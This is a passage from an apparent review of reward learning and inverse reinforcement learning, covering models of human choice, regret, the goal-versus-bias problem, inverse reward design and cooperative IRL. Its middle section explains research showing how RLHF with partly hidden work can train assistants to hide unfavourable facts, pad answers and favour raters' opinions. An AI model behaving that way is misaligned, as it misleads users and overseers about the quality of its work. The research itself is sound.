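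None of the three models is reliable when the learner assumes the wrong discount or is wrong about where actions lead. Suppose a person discounts by 0.8 per step and is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger one in five steps. The larger reward must be worth about 3.05 to them. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.9 would put it at 1.69, because it would mistake the person's impatience for a lack of interest in the reward. In their later work, Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the discount can have large effects. For some rewards, the learned reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one on their scale from 0 to 1, which makes the two nearly unrelated. This is again a worst case, but a worrying one because researchers usually choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily.

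People may not discount future rewards at a constant rate. Behavioural scientists find that hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value, fits human behaviour better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person who values buying a gym membership at −1, working out at −16 and the later benefit at 30, with k = 1. Before joining, the person values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they buy the membership. At the gym, they value the workout and its benefit at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

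A learner that assumes a constant discount rate and no mistakes can explain this only by inferring that the person enjoys paying for memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that for people whose discount rate isn't constant, IRL generally cannot learn enough about the reward to identify the right policy. It isn't obvious which policy is right, since the person wanted to exercise when they joined but later did not. More generally, a learner cannot separate a person's goals from their biases by observing behaviour alone.

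### Judging results or decisions

Comparisons of short clips need a further assumption about what people are comparing. Christiano and colleagues, like most later researchers, assumed that it is the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. If actions have certain outcomes, then

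regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the best total reward still available from a state. The chance of preferring one clip follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in regret in place of the difference in summed reward.

Suppose the mug is 2 metres from the user and each metre it moves earns a reward of −1. One clip shows the arm moving the mug half a metre towards the user, and another shows it moving the mug half a metre away. Both clips have a summed reward of −0.5, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The first has a regret of −2 − (−0.5 − 1.5) = 0, and the second has a regret of −2 − (−0.5 − 2.5) = 1. Most people would surely prefer the first.

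When luck is involved, Knox and colleagues define regret by the expected result of each decision. A lottery ticket that costs 2 and pays 1,000 one time in a thousand loses 1 on average, so buying it has a regret of 1 whether it wins or not. Under the summed-reward model, people prefer a clip of someone buying the winning ticket to a clip of someone keeping their money. An assistant might book a non-refundable room without asking and happen to choose one the user likes. A rater would reward this if they judged the result, but not if they judged the decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending partly on their training and the interface.

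The experiment comparing the two models on real people used a delivery game in which a van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. After people who had misunderstood the game were removed, 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants remained. On comparisons held back for testing, the regret model gave the participants' actual answers a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for a coin toss. The regret model is the better description, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The game had no chance events, so the experiment doesn't show how people judge a lucky gamble.

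The regret model's advantage mattered most when data were scarce. With sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, it produced a near-optimal policy for the van more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one. That result slightly overstates how well the summed-reward model performs, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help it. Without those comparisons, the summed-reward model produced a policy that did worse than moving at random.

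### Raters who see only part of the work

RLHF models people who compare two written answers as Boltzmann choosers responding to the answers' true quality. But when an assistant searches the web or runs programs, people don't see much of its work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Boltzmann formula but bases each choice on what the person believes happened. The person values an option at its average return over the possible courses of events, weighted by how likely they think each one is, given what they saw. Under this model, standard RLHF trains the assistant to maximise how good its work looks.

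Suppose a rater sees a Lisbon itinerary but not the assistant's searches. A hotel without stairs is worth 10 to the user. A hotel with stairs is worth 0, or 2 if the itinerary mentions the stairs, because the user can then book another. If the itinerary doesn't say whether there are stairs, the rater thinks it 80% likely that there are none, and values the hotel at 8. An assistant that has found a hotel with stairs scores 8 if it doesn't mention them and 2 if it does. An assistant that has found a hotel without stairs scores 8 if it doesn't say so, and 9 if it adds a page of evidence that takes reading time worth 1. Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide stairs when it finds them and to pad the itinerary with evidence when it doesn't.

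Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the assistant looks better to the rater while the rater's average overestimate of its work grows. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the assistant's work less, but the true reward falls. They prove that if events fully determine what the rater sees, a policy that appears best to the rater but isn't must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly optimal policy that doesn't also appear best.

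More suspicious raters don't solve the problem. In the hotel example, admitting to the stairs improves the assistant's rating only if the rater's trust in a silent itinerary is below 20%, but padding improves it whenever that trust is below 90%. The example assumes the rater's trust is fixed. A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly would be right on average, but Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic.

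A developer could try to model what raters believe, but the reward may still be ambiguous. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only an average of the two values. A reward that strongly favours suppressing errors can fit the data perfectly. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best. In four simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck.

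These tests used very small environments and simulated raters, so they show how the failure can arise but not how common it is. Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Denison and colleagues in which RLHF led to deceptive behaviour in language models when evaluators saw only part of the work or had little time. Under Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty, confidence rose and accuracy fell, which fits the same pattern because confidence is easier to see than accuracy, although no human rated the answers in that experiment.

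### Raters who favour agreement

Some raters would mislead a reward model even if they could see everything, because they like answers that match their own opinions. Suppose a correct answer is better than a flattering one by 2 points, but the rater adds 1.5 points to whichever answer they agree with. With β = 1, a rater who agrees with the flattering answer picks the correct one 62% of the time, compared with 88% without the bias. If the correct answer were better by only 1 point, the same rater would pick the flattering one 62% of the time.

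This rater fits the Boltzmann formula exactly, so the reward model can predict the ratings perfectly with no sign of a problem, even though it learns quality plus 1.5 points for agreement. A developer could separate the two by using raters who hold opposite opinions. In the 2-point case, a rater who already agrees with the correct answer would pick it 97% of the time, compared with 62% for the rater who disagrees. Converted back into gaps, these rates are 3.5 and 0.5 points. Their midpoint, 2, is the difference in quality, and half the distance between them, 1.5, is the bonus for agreement. This works only if the dataset records what raters thought beforehand and the bonus is equally strong on both sides. Ordinary preference data is unlikely to meet both conditions.

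The best recent evidence that raters reward agreement comes from reward models rather than from raters themselves. Fein and colleagues found that reward models prefer users' wrong suggestions. Raters who reward agreement would produce this preference, but so could a bias in the base model. The raters' bias probably grows when they cannot check the work. For example, someone without time to check whether a hotel has a lift may favour the answer that matches their first guess.

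### When the simple model is good enough

Assistants trained on the assumption of Boltzmann choice work well on most requests, so errors in the assumption don't always do serious damage. It works best when people are close to optimal and their mistakes vary from one occasion to the next. It also helps when data is scarce, because a model can use it to predict behaviour in a new environment from the reward alone.

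The Boltzmann model has more trouble predicting consistent mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who walks to work by a longer route four days running. If the reward is known and favours the shorter route, the Boltzmann model still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day, because it treats each day's mistake as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan suppose that the person makes a noisy choice between whole policies and then sticks to one, so four days on the longer route make a fifth more likely. In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together, their model predicted real players far better than the Boltzmann model did, and matched a model trained on much more human data.

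That experiment tested predictions for a known reward rather than the learning of an unknown one, but the point about independence also applies to raters. If a rater always favours bullet points, more comparisons from that rater will not average out the bias, and adding other raters helps only if their habits differ.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, suggest why the summed-reward model works so well even though it describes people poorly. If people judge clips by regret and a developer fits the summed-reward model, the developer learns each action's advantage instead of its reward. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0 and all other actions have negative advantages, so an agent that treats advantage as reward still acts optimally. In effect, the learned advantage is the true reward with a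 helpful kind of potential shaping.

Knox and colleagues apply this to chat assistants, where each reply is one action. Developers commonly train an assistant to maximise the score of each reply as if the rest of the conversation didn't matter. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a reply can please the user now and cause trouble later. If raters already consider how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, the score is an advantage, and maximising it one reply at a time is correct. The training code is identical in both cases, but the second interpretation requires raters to think ahead, for example by noticing that a cheap flight landing at midnight rules out a hotel whose reception closes at ten.

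The mistake becomes more dangerous when an agent adds up learned scores over many steps. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step's score. Suppose moving the mug a metre towards the user has an advantage of 0 and moving it a metre away has an advantage of −2, but the learned values are all 1.5 too high. Moving the mug away and back then earns −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so the arm can collect reward forever by repeating this loop instead of delivering the coffee. If every such loop had a negative total, the agent would instead hurry to end the task, even when it should carry on.

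In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared agents that added up the learned values with agents that took the highest-valued action at each step. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total learned value correctly predicted which agent would do better. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of each task brought the learned values closer to true advantages but did not reliably remove the bias towards stopping or carrying on.

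## Separating goals from mistakes, and what language models add

A learner can correct for a person's impatience or short-sightedness if it knows about the bias in advance. Ideally it would infer both the biases and the goal from the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of behaviour is enough to separate the two, and argues that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

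### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. The planner turns the reward function into a policy π = p(R), which describes what the person does. They generously assume that the learner knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so it only has to split π into p and R.

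For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy. Someone who steers the mug around the laptop may want the laptop dry and plan well, or want it soaked and plan terribly.

A machine that has to act on this evidence can't avoid the risk of high regret by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. In a single choice between two options with rewards from −1 to 1, the maximum regret is 2. A machine that always picks the first option could have a regret of 2, and one that tosses a coin could still have an average regret of 1. Watching the person doesn't lower these figures, because it rules out no reward functions.

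Amin and Singh's remedy of moving the walls of the maze also fails here. It worked because they assumed that the agent acts optimally in every maze. Without that assumption, any reward can still explain the agent's behaviour, however many mazes we try.

People arguably don't have a single goal and a single way of planning. Someone who buys a gym membership and then goes home instead of working out may have two conflicting goals. Allowing for this makes the learner's job harder, because there are then even more ways to explain the same behaviour as a combination of goals and planning.

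A more useful objection is that evidence other than behaviour could reveal a person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob is betting very confidently. If Alice wants money and goes by the odds, she calls. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the cards, she also calls. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand and lead to the same action, but the calculations behind them differ, so someone who could read Alice's thoughts like a computer program could tell which goal she has. They would first need to know what each variable in the program stood for, which nobody yet knows for a human brain.

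### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Several absurd pairs are very simple by this measure.

| Reward | Planner | What a machine pursuing this reward would do |
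|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | A fixed habit that ignores the reward | Anything at all |
| 1 for doing exactly what the person did, otherwise 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy the person, spills included |
| −1 for doing exactly what the person did, otherwise 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Anything except what the person did |
| The person's real reward with its sign reversed | The person's real planner, which reverses the sign again | Soak the laptop |

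The pairs in the first three rows have short programs because they need little beyond the policy itself. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward turns a program for any pair that fits the behaviour into a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn that into a program for any of these three pairs. If the shortest program that gives a fitting pair is a million bits long, and the extra instructions take 200 bits, each of the three pairs needs at most 1,000,200 bits.

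Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pair people would recognise as correct is considerably longer. It has to describe biases in detail, including why seeing an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as a bias, which people disagree about. In experiments on a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the correct pair needed 1,001,000 bits, a learner that halves a pair's probability for each extra bit would give the fixed habit with no goal at least 2⁸⁰⁰ times the probability of the correct pair.

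This conjecture is the least secure step in the argument. People pursue goals, so the shortest program for their behaviour may well contain something like a goal and a planner. The correct pair could then be about as short as the absurd ones. But simplicity would still give the learner little reason to choose the correct pair, and the sign-reversed pair would be about as short too.

The argument also depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the correct pair is the single character "0" and every other pair needs a huge program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the extra instructions are short. Even a small difference in program length matters, since ten bits change the odds by a factor of about 1,000. But a language with a shorter command for finding the largest number may favour the correct pair, while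 one with a shorter command for finding the smallest may favour its reverse. Relying on those ten bits therefore means relying on the language designer's choice of commands, and the designer would already have to know which pair is correct to design a language that makes it short.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't penalise the fixed habit, which runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the planners in the second and third rows.

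### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about what is never imply what ought to be without some further premise. They use the term "normative assumptions" for the further premises a learner needs, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example is Boltzmann rationality, which treats departures from the best choice as noise. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, as when a guest drops a mug of coffee and we assume it was an accident.

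Researchers often make these assumptions without stating them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. That makes it easy to forget that a preference may be a mistake.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a learner has to assume about people's biases. They simulated people crossing a 14 × 14 grid to reach rewarding squares. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, discounted the future inconsistently, or misjudged the chance that a move would fail. They simulated each kind of person with and without random errors, for 12 in all. The learner saw 8,000 examples of behaviour and used a neural network to imitate the person's planner.

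In one version, the learner was given the person's goal in 7,000 of the tasks. In another, it was given none of the goals but assumed people plan fairly well, so it first trained the network on simulated optimal planners and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. Both versions also assumed a person plans the same way across similar tasks. The table compares them with learners that assumed a fixed kind of planner, and with one that had no starting assumption about how well the person plans. The first results column shows the reward a good planner earns by pursuing the inferred goal, as a share of the maximum.

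| How the learner models planning | Reward earned, average over 12 simulated people | Correct predictions of an optimal person's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known goals | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learns the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learns the planner with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

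The learner in the last row predicted the optimal person's moves best but learned almost nothing about what people wanted. A developer who judged these systems by their predictions would therefore pick the worst one. Assuming only that people plan fairly well was enough to raise the reward from 2.6% to 86.4%.

One drawback of learning the planner was that the network planned imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumes near-optimal planning, the reward for the optimal person rose from about 87% to 98.1%. They conclude that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. But their figures support this only for people who make no random errors. With the exact calculation, the reward was 8.7% for an otherwise optimal person who makes such errors, and it averaged 71.9% over all 12 people, well below the average for either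 learner that started from a reasonable assumption.

In an essay on misspecification in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans explain how a model can predict well and still get the goal wrong. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boredom predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the person's plan could predict all 100, but a few small errors about how the plan works would make it less accurate than the model with the wrong goal.

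They also describe errors about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. Even deciding what counts as an action involves a normative assumption. If a pilot is attacked and hits back by reflex, the data don't show whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values.

In one of their simulations, a person had nine days to finish a tedious task and put it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumed optimal planning with random errors assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person did the task, this learner treated the whole episode as noise and returned roughly to its initial estimate. A learner that allowed for inconsistent discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

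### Assumptions that people have written down

Any human reader would have understood the person with nine days. Novels, advice columns and apologies for late work are full of people who care about something and put it off. In such text, people often say which part was the goal and which was the mistake, as in "I meant to go to the gym but couldn't face it." A language model trained on enough of it should learn many of people's shared normative assumptions.

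The theorem still holds, because writing is behaviour too, and a lifetime of complaints about night flights fits someone who loves them and always lies about it. But a developer can rule that person out by assuming only that people usually mean what they write, which is much easier to accept than a full theory of human bias. In effect, the language model is the sort of programming language that Armstrong and Mindermann excluded. In ordinary English, "she wanted the coffee and tripped" is a much shorter explanation than the one with both signs reversed. People built that language by talking about one another for thousands of years, so it already reflects their views about which explanations are sensible.

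Those shared views can be wrong, though. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems about gambles, such as whether to take a guaranteed $5 or an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the option that pays more on average, while people's real choices correlated with that strategy at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated only moderately with people's real choices, at 0.61. Its predictions of monkeys' choices were less rational and closer to what people chose.

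The same study also tested how the models infer preferences from choices. The models saw 47 choices between sets of sweets and judged how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. People assume that others choose rationally, though people often don't, and the models appear to have learned the same mistaken assumption.

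This is often harmless for an assistant, but occasionally misleading. Suppose a user pays 40 euros for insurance that refunds a 200-euro room in Lisbon if the trip falls through. If the user cares only about the average cost, they must think there is at least a 20% chance of cancelling, and an assistant that reasons this way might put off buying museum tickets. But plenty of people who fully intend to travel buy insurance because they hate losing money. A human travel agent might make the same mistake, so checking the assistant's inferences against other people's judgments would not reveal it.

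Liu, Geng and colleagues tested models from 2024 on gambles, which are a narrow sample of human decisions. Most later studies address the separate question of how models themselves choose. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models with 360 people. The models often scored higher but decided differently. In a betting game, people raised their stakes sharply as the odds improved, while the models' stakes changed much less. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that reasoning before answering moves models further towards choosing the highest average payoff. Bini and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational ones in tasks about beliefs.

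None of this directly shows whether current models still overestimate how rational people are, and the errors aren't all in the same direction. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave two models the age, gender, education and income of real participants and asked them to predict each participant's choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more cautious choices than the participants made. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also found systematic differences between models and people in risky choices, and advises caution in using models to simulate people.

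### Whether language models have solved value specification

A model can handle most everyday requests without an accurate theory of how people gamble, as long as it can infer that someone who asks for coffee doesn't want it spilled on the laptop. Current models make such inferences very well. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this should make people more optimistic about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

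He criticizes arguments from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long considered alignment extremely difficult. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, wrote a parable about a person who wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building but doesn't specify that she should arrive alive and unhurt. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene a fairly realistic portrayal of AI.

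Barnett reads these arguments as describing two difficulties. The first is writing down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and the second is making an AI system care about that function. He argues that GPT-4 came close to solving the first. A developer could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a sensible answer, and it usually did what users meant even when their words were incomplete. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected AI to be unable to understand them. In a clearer restatement a year later, he says that older thought experiments imagined systems that would follow a flawed goal to the letter, which poorly describes how language models behave.

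Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the essay that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the hard part was always getting the right goal into the system's preferences, and that the complexity of human wishes matters because it leaves more to put in. Barnett's side can answer that if a language model can already judge outcomes, the goal can be very short: ask the model what is good, and do that.

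A critic in the same discussion objected that "phone a random person and ask them what's good" is also a very short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Barnett's defenders replied that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. This addresses the practical problem with the phone call, but the system still has to act on the answer when another action would score better on whatever it learned to pursue in training.

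Another defender asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applied to a model instead of a person. Years of helpful behaviour are consistent with a system that wants to help, and also with one that has some other goal and helps because people reward it. Researchers are better placed than they are with Alice because they can inspect every number inside the model, but they still have to work out what those numbers represent.

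Vojta Kovarik, another participant, accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but he doubted whether more powerful systems would continue to under much stronger pressure to achieve results. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that users can't trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters. This seems a better way to frame the disagreement than asking whether a model "really" cares, because people can test whether a model can be tricked.

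The system may also not need exactly human values. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith argues that the motives that matter most are those that lead a system to reject opportunities to go rogue. These motives need not resemble human ones as long as they produce safe behaviour in the situations the system actually meets. On this view, a developer does not need a full account of human values, but the system must act reliably on the part it has.

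## Instructions as evidence about a goal

Most people tell a machine their goal rather than leaving it to infer the goal from their behaviour. Engineers write a reward function, and other people describe the goal in a sentence. The statement is usually incomplete, because people write it with certain situations in mind and the machine is then used in others. The machine can follow the statement literally, or it can treat it as evidence about the goal by considering what the person would have said under each possible goal, given the situation they had in mind.

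### Reading a reward function in context

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as evidence about what its designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she rewards it for reaching the target and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. If there is lava in the way, a robot that takes her reward literally drives straight into it.

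Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reward Alice wrote a proxy for the true reward, which she has in her head. They assume that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour, by the true reward, on the map they have in mind. If w̃ stands for the proxy's weights and w for the true ones,

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

where φ̃ lists how much of each feature the robot would collect on Alice's map by following the proxy. This is Boltzmann rationality again, with reward functions as the options, and β sets how good Alice is at choosing one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true reward:

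P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written.

The robot first works out what it would do on Alice's map if it followed her proxy. It would reach the target mostly over dirt, so φ̃ contains a lot of dirt, little grass and no lava. It then scores that behaviour under each candidate reward and compares the result with the scores for behaviour that other proxies would have produced. A candidate that favours grass does badly, because Alice could easily have written a proxy that sent the robot across the grass. Candidates that differ only in their weight on lava do equally well, because no proxy could make the robot touch lava on a map without any. Reading the proxy therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

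A robot that is uncertain about the reward for crossing lava may still cross it if it chooses the route with the best average score. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the score, the direct route takes 6 steps, 2 of them on lava, and a detour takes 9. The robot assigns equal probability to each lava step changing the score by a further −10, 0 or 10. These average 0, so the direct route averages −6 and beats the detour's −9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample candidate rewards and choose the route whose worst score across them is highest. The direct route could score as low as −26, so the robot takes the detour.

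The proxy rewards were designed for maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot was then tested on maps with 5% lava. It entered the lava less often than a robot that followed the proxy literally, even when it had no lava detector, only 50 sensor readings that varied with the terrain. Both robots did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. For the other robot, it was harder to find candidate rewards that produced the same behaviour as the proxy, because the candidates were weighted sums of the raw readings while the proxy scored the classifier's labels.

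This caution makes the robot avoid anything Alice didn't foresee, even good things such as a pot of gold. Its choice also depends on the baseline it compares each route with, because a reward has no natural zero. Of the baselines that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the robot's expected behaviour on the training map worked best, which in effect makes the robot fall back on what Alice had planned for. They thought the robot should also ask the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* develops that idea.

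### When the person knows they are teaching

Alice writes her proxy for a robot that she expects to follow it. Someone who knows that the robot is trying to learn their goal can choose actions that help it learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone adding teaching or learning as a separate goal.

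In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If they ignore their effect on the robot, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, takes 0.25 as its best estimate and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, their own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. By the same calculation, the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

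Ordinary IRL assumes that the human acts as if the robot weren't there. Someone acting that way would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. A good teacher breaks this assumption. In a simulated navigation task, an expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, while a teaching demonstrator visited both good places. Across 500 random reward functions, a robot running ordinary IRL learned the rewards better from the teaching demonstrations than from the expert ones.

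Finding the best pair of strategies for such a game is hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In the resulting solutions, the human still taught, and the robot interpreted the human's behaviour as teaching.

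*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of these games in which the robot can learn the goal from a single action. Suppose a person who wants a tower could start with a red or a blue block, but a person who wants a wall could start only with the blue one. If the person picks blue, an ordinary IRL learner still gives the tower a probability of one third. A learner that knows it is being taught can rule the tower out, because a teacher who wanted a tower would have picked red. The paper shows that there is a limit to what standard methods can infer in such games, and that reasoning about teaching removes it.

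### What silence can reveal

The same reasoning applies to language. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) builds on Rational Speech Acts, a theory from cognitive science. The theory begins with an imaginary literal listener, who accepts every goal that fits the sentence. A speaker then favours sentences that would lead the literal listener to the right goal. Finally, a pragmatic listener works backwards from the sentence to the goal that would have made the speaker choose it.

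Suppose a user wants the arm to avoid either the laptop alone or both the laptop and the table, and the two goals are equally likely. "Avoid the laptop" is true of both goals, so a literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of one half. A literal listener who hears "avoid the laptop and the table" is certain of the wider goal. If speakers choose each sentence in proportion to the probability a literal listener would give their actual goal, someone with the wider goal uses the longer sentence twice as often as the shorter one.

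| What the user says | If they want to avoid the laptop only | If they want to avoid both |
|---|---|---|
| "Avoid the laptop" | Always | 1 time in 3 |
| "Avoid the laptop and the table" | Never | 2 times in 3 |

A pragmatic listener who hears "avoid the laptop" therefore gives the narrow goal a probability of

(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓) = ¾

The user's silence about the table was enough to raise the probability that they don't mind it from 50% to 75%. For a more careful speaker, who would mention the table eight times in nine if they minded it, the probability would rise to 90%.

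All of this assumes that the speaker thought of the table. If they didn't, they would say "avoid the laptop" whichever goal they had, and the probability should stay at 50%. If there is an even chance that they thought of it, the probability should be 60%. The listener can't tell from the sentence alone whether they did. A listener that always answers 75% will be too confident with forgetful speakers, which is dangerous because it will treat things they forgot as things they don't care about.

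Inverse reward design avoids this error with the lava because it takes into account the map Alice had in mind. If that map had been full of lava and she had still given lava no penalty, her silence would have been good evidence that she didn't mind it. Similarly, if a user planning a weekend in Lisbon has just looked at photographs of a hotel's staircase and doesn't mention it, their silence is more informative than silence from someone who has seen only the price.

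*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models adapt to speakers whose omissions are misleading. The models built block structures from instructions that sometimes left out a colour or a number. The natural guess is that the missing detail matches the previous structure, so a yellow stack that follows a red stack of three should also have three blocks. This guess was always right for a speaker called Pragmatic Pia, but it was wrong for eight of the twelve incomplete instructions from another speaker, Literal Lisa.

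The builder earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each question. Under this scoring, guessing is better than asking only if the guess has more than a 75% chance of being right. A builder who had learned how the two speakers differ would never question Pia and would question Lisa about every incomplete instruction. The table shows the average number of questions each model asked each speaker.

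| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models treated the two speakers very differently, although at least one noticed a difference between them. In a separate experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 instead of asking questions. GPT-5.1's ratings for incomplete instructions were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, the largest difference of the three, yet it asked almost no questions when it could. Claude's ratings differed by only 0.1. Afterwards, the models also wrongly said that Lisa left out information more often, although both speakers did so equally often.

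These models date from 2025, and twelve incomplete instructions give a builder little time to learn about a speaker. People did adapt, though. Participants who asked at least one question asked in 37% of trials with Lisa and 28% of trials with Pia, even though nobody answered them.

### Instructions and descriptions

A person's choice of words can also show why they want something. In an example from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried et al., 2022), a user says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. The user could have said "the expensive flight", so their wording suggests that the airline mattered more and leaves open how they feel about price. A learner that sees only which flight they chose might conclude that they like expensive flights.

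Lin and colleagues' model assumes that speakers are partly trying to get the right flight now and partly describing their preferences for later. The probability of a sentence is a weighted average:

P(sentence) = α · P(sentence | getting this flight) + (1 − α) · P(sentence | describing preferences)

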